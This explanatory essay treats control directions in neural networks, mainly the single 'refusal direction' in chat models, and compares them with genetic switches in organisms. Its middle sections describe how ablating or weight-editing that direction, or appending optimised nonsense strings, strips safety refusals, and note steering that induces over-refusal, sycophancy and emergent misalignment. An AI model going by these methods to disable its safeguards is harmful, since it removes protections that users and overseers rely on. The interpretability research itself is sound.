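# Why neural networks develop single directions that control complex behaviours

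## What does it mean for one direction to control a behaviour?

A control direction is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that changes a whole behaviour when added or removed. The best-studied example is refusal in chat models, which developers train to decline harmful requests and answer the rest. Removing one direction from such a model makes it answer most of the requests it used to decline. If the same direction is added, the model declines even harmless requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga. Neither intervention requires any other change to the model's billions of parameters.

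Developers don't deliberately build in a single direction that controls a behaviour. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the model's outputs, and the usual procedure doesn't measure how easily a person could redirect the finished network. This raises the question of why it is so easy to redirect. The answer matters for safety because an attacker can turn refusal off by the same means a researcher uses to turn it on.

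### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at each of its layers. Just as two numbers mark a point on a plane, the several thousand numbers in an activation mark a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how much to change each number relative to the others.

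The activations that matter here come from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

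A layer writes to the stream by adding a vector. A researcher can intervene on a direction the same way, by adding a vector by hand, and the later layers read the sum. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no preferred axes. Rotating the whole space, and rotating the weights that read from it and write to it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a concept to occupy one number in the list. A direction is the more natural place to look because it can mix all the numbers.

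### From base model to assistant

A model first goes through pretraining, by far the longest stage, in which it learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which is also when they train it to refuse.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of one such process in *Olmo 3*. Their base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to handle long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

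Post-training usually has several parts, which the benchmark paper *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as follows. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on pairs of a prompt and a good response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, without a separate model to score them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model produce its own answers and rewards those that pass a rule-based check. Models differ in which parts they use and in what order. Among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one variant of Olmo 3 skips SFT.

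### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The usual way to find a control direction is almost embarrassingly simple. Take a set of prompts $A$ that bring out the behaviour and a contrasting set $B$ that do not. Run the model on both, record the activation $\mathbf{x}(t)$ for each prompt $t$ at one chosen layer and token position, average within each set, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\mathbf{x}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

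The vector $\mathbf{r}$ is the difference in means. Dividing it by its length gives a unit direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. The component of any activation $\mathbf{x}$ along that direction is the single number $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x}$, calculated by multiplying $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and $\mathbf{x}$ entry by entry and adding up the products.

Addition pushes the activation along the direction by a chosen amount $\alpha$:

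$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

A direction with a chosen length, added in this way while the model runs, is a steering vector. Ablation removes whatever component the activation already has and leaves the rest alone:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

A two-dimensional example shows how ablation and addition work. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference in means is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new activation, (5, 2), has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 along this direction. Ablation subtracts 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68) and leaves (2.24, −1.68), whose component along the direction is zero. Adding twice the unit direction to the original activation gives (6.2, 3.6), with a component of 6.6. In both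 cases, the part of the activation at right angles to the direction keeps its length of 2.8. The arithmetic is the same with thousands of dimensions, and ablation still changes the activation only along this one direction.

Adding a direction shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablating it changes each activation in proportion to its component along that direction. Ablation is therefore a less disruptive way to switch a behaviour off, because it has little effect on prompts where the behaviour was never active.

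### The refusal result

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported the founding result in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had used preference training to make their models safe and others only fine-tuning on examples, so the result does not depend on one training method.

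For each model, they computed differences in means between 128 harmful instructions, drawn from existing collections of such requests, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They did this at every layer and at every token position between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer, which gave many candidate directions per model. They then used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose the candidate whose ablation reduced refusal most, provided that adding it also induced refusal and that ablating it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only suppress the words that begin refusals.

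Then they tested the chosen direction on new prompts. To remove refusal, they ablated the direction at every layer and every token position, so that no later layer could write it back, and gave the model 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including malware, fraud and harassment. They checked each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot", and used a classifier to rate whether the content was safe. Without intervention, the chat models refused nearly all the requests. For Llama 3 8B, ablation cut the share of answers with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share rated safe from 97% to 15%. The two scores differ because an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, when an edited Llama 3 70B was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round.

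To induce refusal, they added $\mathbf{r}$ at full length, only at the layer it came from, and gave the models 100 harmless instructions. The models refused these too. Gemma 7B, for example, warned that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The ablation left other abilities mostly intact. On tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, the average loss was below one percentage point. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on the knowledge test MMLU. However, Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points in mathematics, and all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues suspect that TruthfulQA was affected because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models tend to refuse. The edited model could still produce the wording of a refusal, and it repeated the sentence "I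 cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to.

None of this requires intervening while the model runs. One can edit each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream,

$$W' = W - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}W,$$

so that it never writes along the direction, and the effect is mathematically the same as ablation. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, Qwen models edited in this way complied with 78% to 84%, against 7% to 10% before. The Llama 2 models were more complicated. The edited 7B version complied with 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), but with only 22.6% under its default system prompt, which tells it to be safe. For the 70B version the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The same safety prompt made little difference to edited Qwen models. So Llama 2 seems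 to have some route to safe behaviour that does not run through the direction, and an explicit instruction can open it.

### "Necessary" and "sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, in an experimental rather than a logical sense. "Necessary" means that when researchers remove the direction, the model mostly stops refusing requests it would otherwise refuse. "Sufficient" means that when they add the direction, the model refuses harmless requests it would otherwise answer.

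Both claims have limits. The direction is sufficient only with the rest of the network in place, because the later layers still have to turn it into the words of a refusal. The strength of its effect also varies by model. On the prompts used to select the direction, adding it brought the average log-odds of a refusal to 6.85 in Gemma 7B, or more than 900 to one, but only to 0.126 in Llama 3 70B, which is close to even odds. The selection procedure looked for a direction that passed both tests, so the result shows that each model tested has at least one such direction, but not that it has only one or that every model has one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds none that removes refusal from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Over-Refusal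 and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replicated the original effect but found it weaker, with refusals of harmful requests falling from 68% to 20%.

One experiment suggests that a model also uses the refusal direction when nobody is intervening on its activations. Automated search can find nonsense strings that make a chat model comply with a harmful request when added after it. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string cut the activation's alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless prompt, while a random string of the same length left it high. This result comes from one string in one model, so more evidence of this kind is needed.

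It is not clear what the refusal direction represents. Arditi and colleagues allow that it might represent harm or danger, with refusal as a consequence. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests this by comparing two directions. One is extracted at the last token of the user's instruction, where activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, and the other at the last token of the whole prompt, where they cluster by whether the model will refuse. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, but the two have different effects when the request is followed by a question about whether it could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The model would decline a request and still classify it as harmless, so the refusal direction seems to control the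 response rather than represent the reason for it.

### Reading is not controlling

That test depends on the distinction between using a direction to detect a concept and using it to control behaviour. A probe uses the component of an activation along a direction to predict whether a concept is present. A steering vector changes the activation, and thereby the output. A direction that works well for one purpose may not work well for the other.

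A small example shows why this can fail. Suppose the first number in an activation is the strength of a concept plus an unrelated quantity, such as text length, and the second number is that quantity alone. The best way to read the concept is to subtract the second number from the first, which means reading along (1, −1), because this cancels text length and leaves only the concept. But the concept changes only the first number, so if text length is on average the same with and without the concept, the difference in means points along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) changes the second number, which represents only text length, as much as the first.

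Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in practice. They built a continuous family of directions,

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu},$$

where $\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula discounts directions in which the classes are noisy, as the subtraction in the example does. When $\lambda$ is very large, the noise drops out of the formula and only the difference in means remains. They tried directions along this family for truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models, always at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that no direction could win just by pushing harder.

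In all six combinations of model and concept, the directions that read the concept best were towards the small-$\lambda$ end. Given one example with the concept and one without, they ranked the pair correctly 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference in means. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best-reading direction moved the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as the difference in means did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference in means. Probes can therefore steer, but they are not guaranteed to.

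*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) shows that a concept can sometimes be read from a model's activations but not steered, because the direction that separates it does not line up with the part of the network that produces the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general reason. They measured how strongly the output of four language models reacts to a small push in each direction of the residual stream. In any given context, the sensitivity is concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions (the range of medians across the models), or about 1% of the dimensions, so a push in most other directions hardly changes the output. The output was 26% more sensitive to difference-in-means directions than to probe directions, and 90% more sensitive to them than to random directions.

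For this reason, only an intervention can show that a direction controls a behaviour. Reading a concept from a direction with high accuracy is not evidence that the direction controls the behaviour.

### Other behaviours

Researchers have also reported control directions for behaviours other than refusal. Sadeghi and Becker shift a model towards true answers using the difference in means between true and false ones. For sentiment, the difference between positive and negative reviews raises the odds of positive words over negative ones. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues steer models towards evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous responses. Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a steering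 vector can also cause it in Qwen3.5-27B, most severely at moderate strength.

These experiments mostly add a direction, whereas the refusal work also removes one, so the evidence for refusal is stronger. A difference in means also includes everything else that differs between the two sets of texts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that its misalignment direction, an average over 50 pairs of responses, may partly encode the responses' content or style.

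### Three things to explain

"Why is there a refusal direction?" is really three questions, and an explanation can succeed on one and fail on the others.

A transformer contains many nonlinear operations, so refusal could have depended on activations in a nonlinear way that required a different push for every prompt. Some of the apparent linearity comes from the method, since subtracting one average from another gives a direction in any network. But the same push also works on prompts that weren't used to compute it, which the method doesn't guarantee. The additive residual stream makes this result less surprising, but not inevitable.

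If fifty independent directions could each trigger refusal, removing one would not have stopped the model from refusing. The control may have so few dimensions partly because the output is sensitive to only a small number of directions. This cannot fully explain it, because Shafran and Geva find that the sensitive directions change from one context to the next, while the refusal direction is one fixed vector that works across many kinds of request.

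A single linear direction can have a trivial effect, such as making the word "sorry" more likely. The refusal direction has a much broader one. It applies to requests about malware and requests about harassment, and it shapes whole answers as well as their opening words. This breadth makes it look like a switch and invites comparison with organisms, which can also change a great deal through a few simple controls. Biologists have theories of why organisms can do this, based on evolvability (the capacity to produce useful heritable variation) and modularity (organisation into parts that can change separately). Whether those theories apply to networks depends partly on how far one direction alone controls the behaviour.

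## How single are these directions?

Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal, but their result does not show how many other directions would do the same, or whether a single mechanism underlies them. A theory that predicts one direction would fail if networks turned out to have dozens.

### Searching instead of averaging

A difference in means cannot reveal a second direction, because the formula has only one output. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, replaced the averaging with a search. They freeze the model, start from a random vector, and improve the vector by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes it in whatever way most reduces a penalty. The penalty has three parts:

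$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The ablation term is high if the model still refuses harmful prompts after the vector is ablated. The addition term is high if adding the vector fails to make the model refuse harmless prompts. The retain term is high if ablating the vector changes the model's answers to harmless prompts. The three $\lambda$ weights set how much each term counts.

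On Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, ablating the optimised directions from this search removed refusals about as well as ablating the difference in means, and subtracting them worked better on average. Ablating them also caused a 40% smaller drop in TruthfulQA scores on average. Gemma 2 2B's score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 after ablating the difference in means, but only to 51.4 after ablating the optimised direction. So part of what the difference in means removes is not needed for refusal.

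### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several directions at once. They looked for vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$, all orthogonal (at right angles to one another), such that every mixture of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

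A concept cone contains every mixture of a set of refusal directions in which no weight is negative. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane between them. Negative weights are excluded because subtracting a refusal direction weakens refusal, so a mixture with both positive and negative weights could cancel itself out.

To test each cone, they drew 256 random directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although more of the sampled directions worked badly as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, this decline was faster in smaller models. A plausible reason is that their residual streams have fewer dimensions, with 1,536 in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. The search may have missed other regions, but the cones it found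 span very few of the thousands of dimensions available.

A single mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose a later layer adds two numbers in the activation and triggers a refusal when the total exceeds 4. A harmful prompt produces (3, 3) and a harmless one produces (1, 1). Ablating the direction (1, 0) from the harmful activation leaves (0, 3), which totals 3, so the model complies. Ablating (0, 1), or any direction between the two, also makes the model comply. Adding three units of any of these directions to the harmless activation raises its total to at least 5, so the model refuses. The network therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though refusal depends on a single sum.

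### Orthogonal directions can still interfere

Orthogonal directions can still affect each other. Ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at the layer where a researcher intervenes, but the next layer computes its output from the altered stream, and that output may depend on both directions. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

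They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer examined. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They added this requirement to the penalty and searched for directions independent of the difference in means and of every direction already found. They found several, and each removed refusals better than a random vector did, though later ones generally worked less well.

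The best evidence that these independent directions do different things comes from ablating them together. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose with each added direction, and with four it exceeded the share reached by ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar increase, apparently because those vectors all capture the same signal.

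The search was also biased towards directions that act like the difference in means. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every new direction to reproduce refusals and compliant answers that they had generated by steering with the difference in means. The search may therefore have missed mechanisms that work differently.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven sets of prompts, which cover harmful or inappropriate requests, requests beyond a model's abilities, requests too vague or incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. For each set, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 prompts of that kind and 32 benign ones.

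In Gemma 2 9B, the eleven directions were clearly different. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to orthogonal. Sampling error does not explain this, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had similarities above 0.95.

Adding any of the directions nevertheless had much the same result. At the highest strength reported for Gemma, every direction made the model decline at least 92% of the prompts it should decline and at least 93% of those it should answer. This agreement is weak evidence that the directions are alike, since any strong enough push towards refusal will make the model refuse everything. The results at a middle strength are more informative. The model declined 91% to 99% of the prompts it should decline, depending on the direction, but the over-refusal rate ranged from 38% to 82%. The directions therefore differ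 in how strongly a push of a given length acts, but they share a trade-off, as over-refusal rose with every direction as the push grew.

The choice of direction affected the wording more. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for incomplete requests replied "I can't understand what you're saying". With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it said it had no feelings and could not act in the real world. The effect was clearest in Gemma. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, most directions produced mainly refusals on safety or ethical grounds.

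Ablation gave a different pattern. The researchers pooled prompts of all eleven kinds that each model had refused. Ablating the direction for a single category stopped at most 14% of these refusals in Gemma and 39% in Llama, and from 1% to 74% in Qwen. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories stopped 81%, 70% and 87%, respectively. The exact figures for single categories are uncertain, because another test in the same study found that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while in the pooled test ablating the main safety direction stopped under 2% of Gemma's refusals.

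### Many signals, one output

These results look contradictory only if each direction has to be a separate switch. Suppose instead that the direction for category $i$ is the sum of a part common to all categories and a part of its own,

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{e}_i,$$

where all these parts have length 1 and are orthogonal. Suppose too that the component along $\mathbf{c}$ decides whether the model refuses, while $\mathbf{e}_i$ affects only the wording. Any two category directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but adding either one increases the shared component by the same amount.

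Ablation behaves differently. If the activation is $\mathbf{d}_2$ and a researcher ablates $\mathbf{d}_1$, the result is

$$\mathbf{d}_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{d}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{e}_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{e}_1.$$

Half of the shared component remains, which may be enough for a refusal. Averaging all eleven directions gives $\mathbf{c} + \bar{\mathbf{e}}$, where the individual parts have mostly cancelled. Ablating this average from any $\mathbf{d}_i$ leaves $\mathbf{e}_i - \bar{\mathbf{e}}$, with nothing along $\mathbf{c}$. One shared output can therefore produce distinct directions that have similar effects when added, weak effects when ablated singly, and a strong effect when their average is ablated.

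The cosine similarities alone would be poor evidence for this account. Ten of the eleven directions were computed with the same pool of benign prompts, which meant subtracting nearly the same average each time. If three vectors of equal length are orthogonal, subtracting the third from each of the other two gives results with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, even though the original two had a similarity of zero. The evidence for a shared output has to come from the interventions.

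Some of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, the researchers ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. About 880 of the top thousand were the same in all eleven categories. Using the same benign prompts for every category probably inflates this overlap too. But adding the average direction of a category's top ten features also raised refusal and over-refusal together, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

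### Harmfulness and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that harmfulness, one of the signals that contribute to refusal, has its own direction. This direction can make a model judge a harmless request to be harmful. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1.

Subtracting the harmfulness direction also changes the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No" when it is asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also has little effect on the harmfulness signal. The simplest reading is that harmfulness comes before refusal, and that an attack can break the link between them. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation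 and proposes fine-tuning that ties the two directions together.

Harmfulness directions also vary more from one type of risk to another than refusal directions do. We would expect this if different reasons for refusing converge on a common response. The finding of eleven distinct refusal directions is compatible with this, because those include refusals of vague and impossible requests, and the directions for the safety categories were more alike.

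The harmfulness direction may partly reflect accidental differences between the two sets of prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction the same way, at the last token of the instruction. In 71 of 75 training runs, the component along that direction depended on which token came last. An accidental difference like this could explain a direction that only separates prompts, but it less easily explains one that reverses a model's answer about whether a request is harmful.

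### Looking for a second vector, and an eighth

Researchers have also looked beyond the first direction for behaviours other than refusal. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the gains models make from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example in mathematics and science. They froze the original model, added one trainable vector at each of several layers, and trained the vectors to make it imitate the reinforcement-trained model. The vectors recovered more than 85% of the gain on most tasks.

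They then froze the first set of vectors and trained a second, with each vector orthogonal to the earlier one at its layer, and repeated the process for further sets. They tested each set on its own. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy on a science benchmark and the eighth reached 62.0%. The first set worked best, but many others also worked. Later sets generally did worse, though the drop was smaller in larger models.

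The model may not have eight separate mechanisms for science questions. Cai and colleagues made the added vectors orthogonal, but they didn't do the same for the changes those vectors cause in later layers. The refusal experiments showed that orthogonal interventions can affect one another through later layers, so all eight vectors might end up causing the same internal change.

The same work also found that adding the same vector to every token worked less well near the output than in the lower and middle layers. Letting the vector's strength depend on the token helped, even with only one direction per layer, and allowing more directions helped further.

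### Curved representations

All of these methods assume that moving in a straight line is the right way to change a behaviour, which is not true for some concepts. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lie in order around a loop. No single vector can represent "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday.

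They fitted a smooth curve, or manifold, through the averages and compared moving between days along the curve with moving in a straight line. At 50 points along each route, they replaced the model's activation and recorded the probability of each answer. Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and at some points unrelated words became more likely than any one day.

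The results were similar for months, letters and ages. By one measure, outputs along the straight line strayed on average 2.8 times further from the model's normal outputs than those along the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, and the path they found was closer to the curve than the straight line was. The path matched the curve least well for ages.

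They repeated the comparison with a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Moving along the curve took the car smoothly up the hill, while moving along the straight path made it blur and then jump to its destination. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a plain-language account by the company where much of this work took place, attributes such failures to "voids" in activation space that the network cannot handle. It also acknowledges that steering vectors work well when the underlying geometry is linear.

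It is not yet known whether refusal is linear in this sense. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test it and leave it to future work. The success of the refusal direction does not settle the question. In the weekday experiment, both routes begin and end at the same activations and differ only in between. Most refusal experiments check whether the model refuses or complies, which are the two ends of the route, so they would miss a curve in the middle.

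### Does the method presuppose its answer?

A difference in means is one vector whether refusal has one mechanism or fifty, so its existence is no evidence of a single mechanism.

Ablating one vector removed nearly all refusals in many of the models that Arditi and colleagues tested. This is strong evidence against dozens of equal and separate controls, but it does not exclude two or three. Suppose there were fifty equally common kinds of harmful request, and each triggered refusal through its own orthogonal direction. The difference in means would be an average of the fifty, and ablating it would remove only one-fiftieth of the signal from any given request, so the model would keep refusing. With two directions, ablation would remove half of each signal, which might be enough to stop the refusals.

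A better test varies the number of directions. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, extracted one, two, three or five directions and tested both adding and ablating them. They say a behaviour needs $t$ dimensions if control improves up to $t$ directions and then levels off. Control over refusals of harmful requests was already close to its maximum with one direction in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

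They also extracted the directions in three different ways. All three gave effective control in Qwen and two did in Llama, even though the directions were distinct. This agrees with the concept cone result that any one of several different directions is enough to control the behaviour.

The same test gave a very different result for what Wang and colleagues call refusal in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline every request. Even five directions did not control it. Ablating them had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. Ablating the direction for safety refusals also did little. However, they extracted the general directions from the ends of finished responses. Those directions may reflect a refusal that has just occurred and have little effect on whether the model refuses, so the result does not prove that general refusal has a complicated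 geometry. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* similarly reports that activations for harmless requests that are mistakenly refused vary along more directions than those for harmful requests, though this does not show that more directions control those refusals.

Gradient search has the opposite weakness to averaging. It may find directions that the model rarely uses, because it can adjust thousands of numbers until something works. Wollschläger and colleagues checked this by searching for nonsense text that would suppress one of their independent directions when added to a prompt. The text they found made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. An input can therefore suppress that direction, but this does not show how much the direction matters for ordinary requests.

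### The claim that needs explaining

In most of the chat models tested, one fixed direction is enough to switch refusals of harmful requests on or off, but it is one of several that would work. These directions span at least a few dimensions, and some of them contribute separately, so the claim that refusal is a single direction is too strong. The effect of ablating one direction also varies by model. In informal tests, it removes most refusals from Qwen 1.8B but few from Llama 3.2 1B.

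A more defensible claim is that many directions converge on the same behaviour. Different reasons for refusing have different directions, but pushing a model's activations along almost any of them raises the same tendency to refuse, and ablating one well-chosen direction can remove most of that tendency. A theory of control directions has to explain why training connects many signals to an output that a few dimensions can control.

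## Why can organisms be redirected by a few simple switches?

In animals, one gene can similarly set off the construction of a whole organ. In 1995, Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on a fruit fly gene called *eyeless* in parts of the body where it is normally inactive, and the flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, describe these eyes as complete. They had a cornea, bristles, pigment and light-sensitive cells, and responded electrically to light.

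*Eyeless* signals cells to start building an eye, but it does not contain a plan of the eye. Building one takes many other genes, which leg cells already have because nearly every cell in an animal carries the full set. The experiment supplied only the signal. Wagner and Altenberg find it remarkable that this was enough, and that the process then ran almost flawlessly in the wrong tissue. The parts of the eye were still arranged correctly, and only its location on the body changed.

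### How genes map onto traits

An organism's genotype is its genetic make-up, its phenotype is the resulting body and behaviour, and the genotype–phenotype map is the rule connecting the two. Mutations occur without regard to what would be useful, but the map determines how they can change the phenotype. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, give human legs as an example. Leg length varies considerably between people, but one person's legs rarely differ much in length, so genetic differences mostly lengthen or shorten both together.

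Evolvability depends on this map. Wagner and Altenberg define it as the genome's ability to produce variants that are better adapted. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* contrasts this with Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart's broader definition, the capacity to generate heritable variation, whether or not it is useful. Both definitions concern the variation an organism could produce, not the variation already present in a population. Wagner and Altenberg compare this potential to solubility, which sugar has even while it is dry.

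Early attempts to evolve computer programs showed that evolvability is not automatic. In 1959, Friedberg tried mutating program code and selecting the best results, but nearly every mutation scrambled what the program did, so selection had nothing to build on. Koza succeeded in 1992 by representing each program as a tree and recombining whole branches. Both methods relied on random change and selection, but they represented programs differently, which affected what a random change could do.

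One obstacle to improvement is pleiotropy, where one gene affects many traits. Suppose a mutation improves one trait but has an even chance of harming each of the other traits it affects. The chance that it harms none of them is one in four if it affects two others, but less than one in a million if it affects twenty. A complex organism in which every gene affected every trait could therefore hardly improve.

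Wagner and Altenberg argue that modularity avoids this. In a modular genotype–phenotype map, a gene's effects fall mainly on traits that serve the same function. One group of genes might affect four traits involved in seeing, and another group three traits involved in flying, with few effects across the two groups. A single gene can still have a large effect. In the experiment, *eyeless* affected a great many traits, but they all belonged to an eye. A gene like this can make a large change and still leave the organism working, because it changes all the traits that have to change together.

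### A signal that does not specify the response

Modularity explains why a change stays within one part of the organism, but not why such a simple signal can cause it. Kirschner and Gerhart proposed an answer in a 1998 paper, based on four properties of cells and embryos: versatile proteins, weak linkage, exploratory mechanisms, and the division of the genome and the body into compartments (Reflections on Papers Past, *Revisiting Kirschner & Gerhart 1998*, 2025).

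Weak linkage is the property most relevant to switches. Gerhart and Kirschner (2007), in *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, define it by two features. First, the signal acts on the response through an intermediary, so the two do not have to fit each other chemically. Second, the response can be far more complex than the signal, because the responding process already has that response built in. The linkage is called "weak" because the signal specifies little about the response, though its effect can be large.

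Typically, a process can produce its output unaided but also inhibits itself, and a signal lets it run by interfering with the inhibition. Gerhart and Kirschner's simplest examples are switch proteins, which flip spontaneously between an active and an inactive shape and are usually inactive. Suppose such a protein is active 1% of the time, so the odds of finding it active are 1 to 99. A molecule that binds more strongly to the active shape holds the protein in that shape for longer. If this multiplies the odds by a thousand, the protein is active 91% of the time. The molecule only selects one of two existing shapes, and it need not resemble anything the protein acts on.

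With strong linkage, by contrast, the signal has to match the response closely, as an enzyme's target has to fit the enzyme, so changing the response would often require a matching change in the signal. Weak linkage removes this constraint, so an old process can easily evolve a new trigger. Harvard Magazine's *Better Living through Evolution* (2005), in its account of Kirschner and Gerhart's book *The Plausibility of Life*, explains that new triggers also arise readily, because genetic regulatory signals are often very short stretches of DNA to which regulatory proteins can bind.

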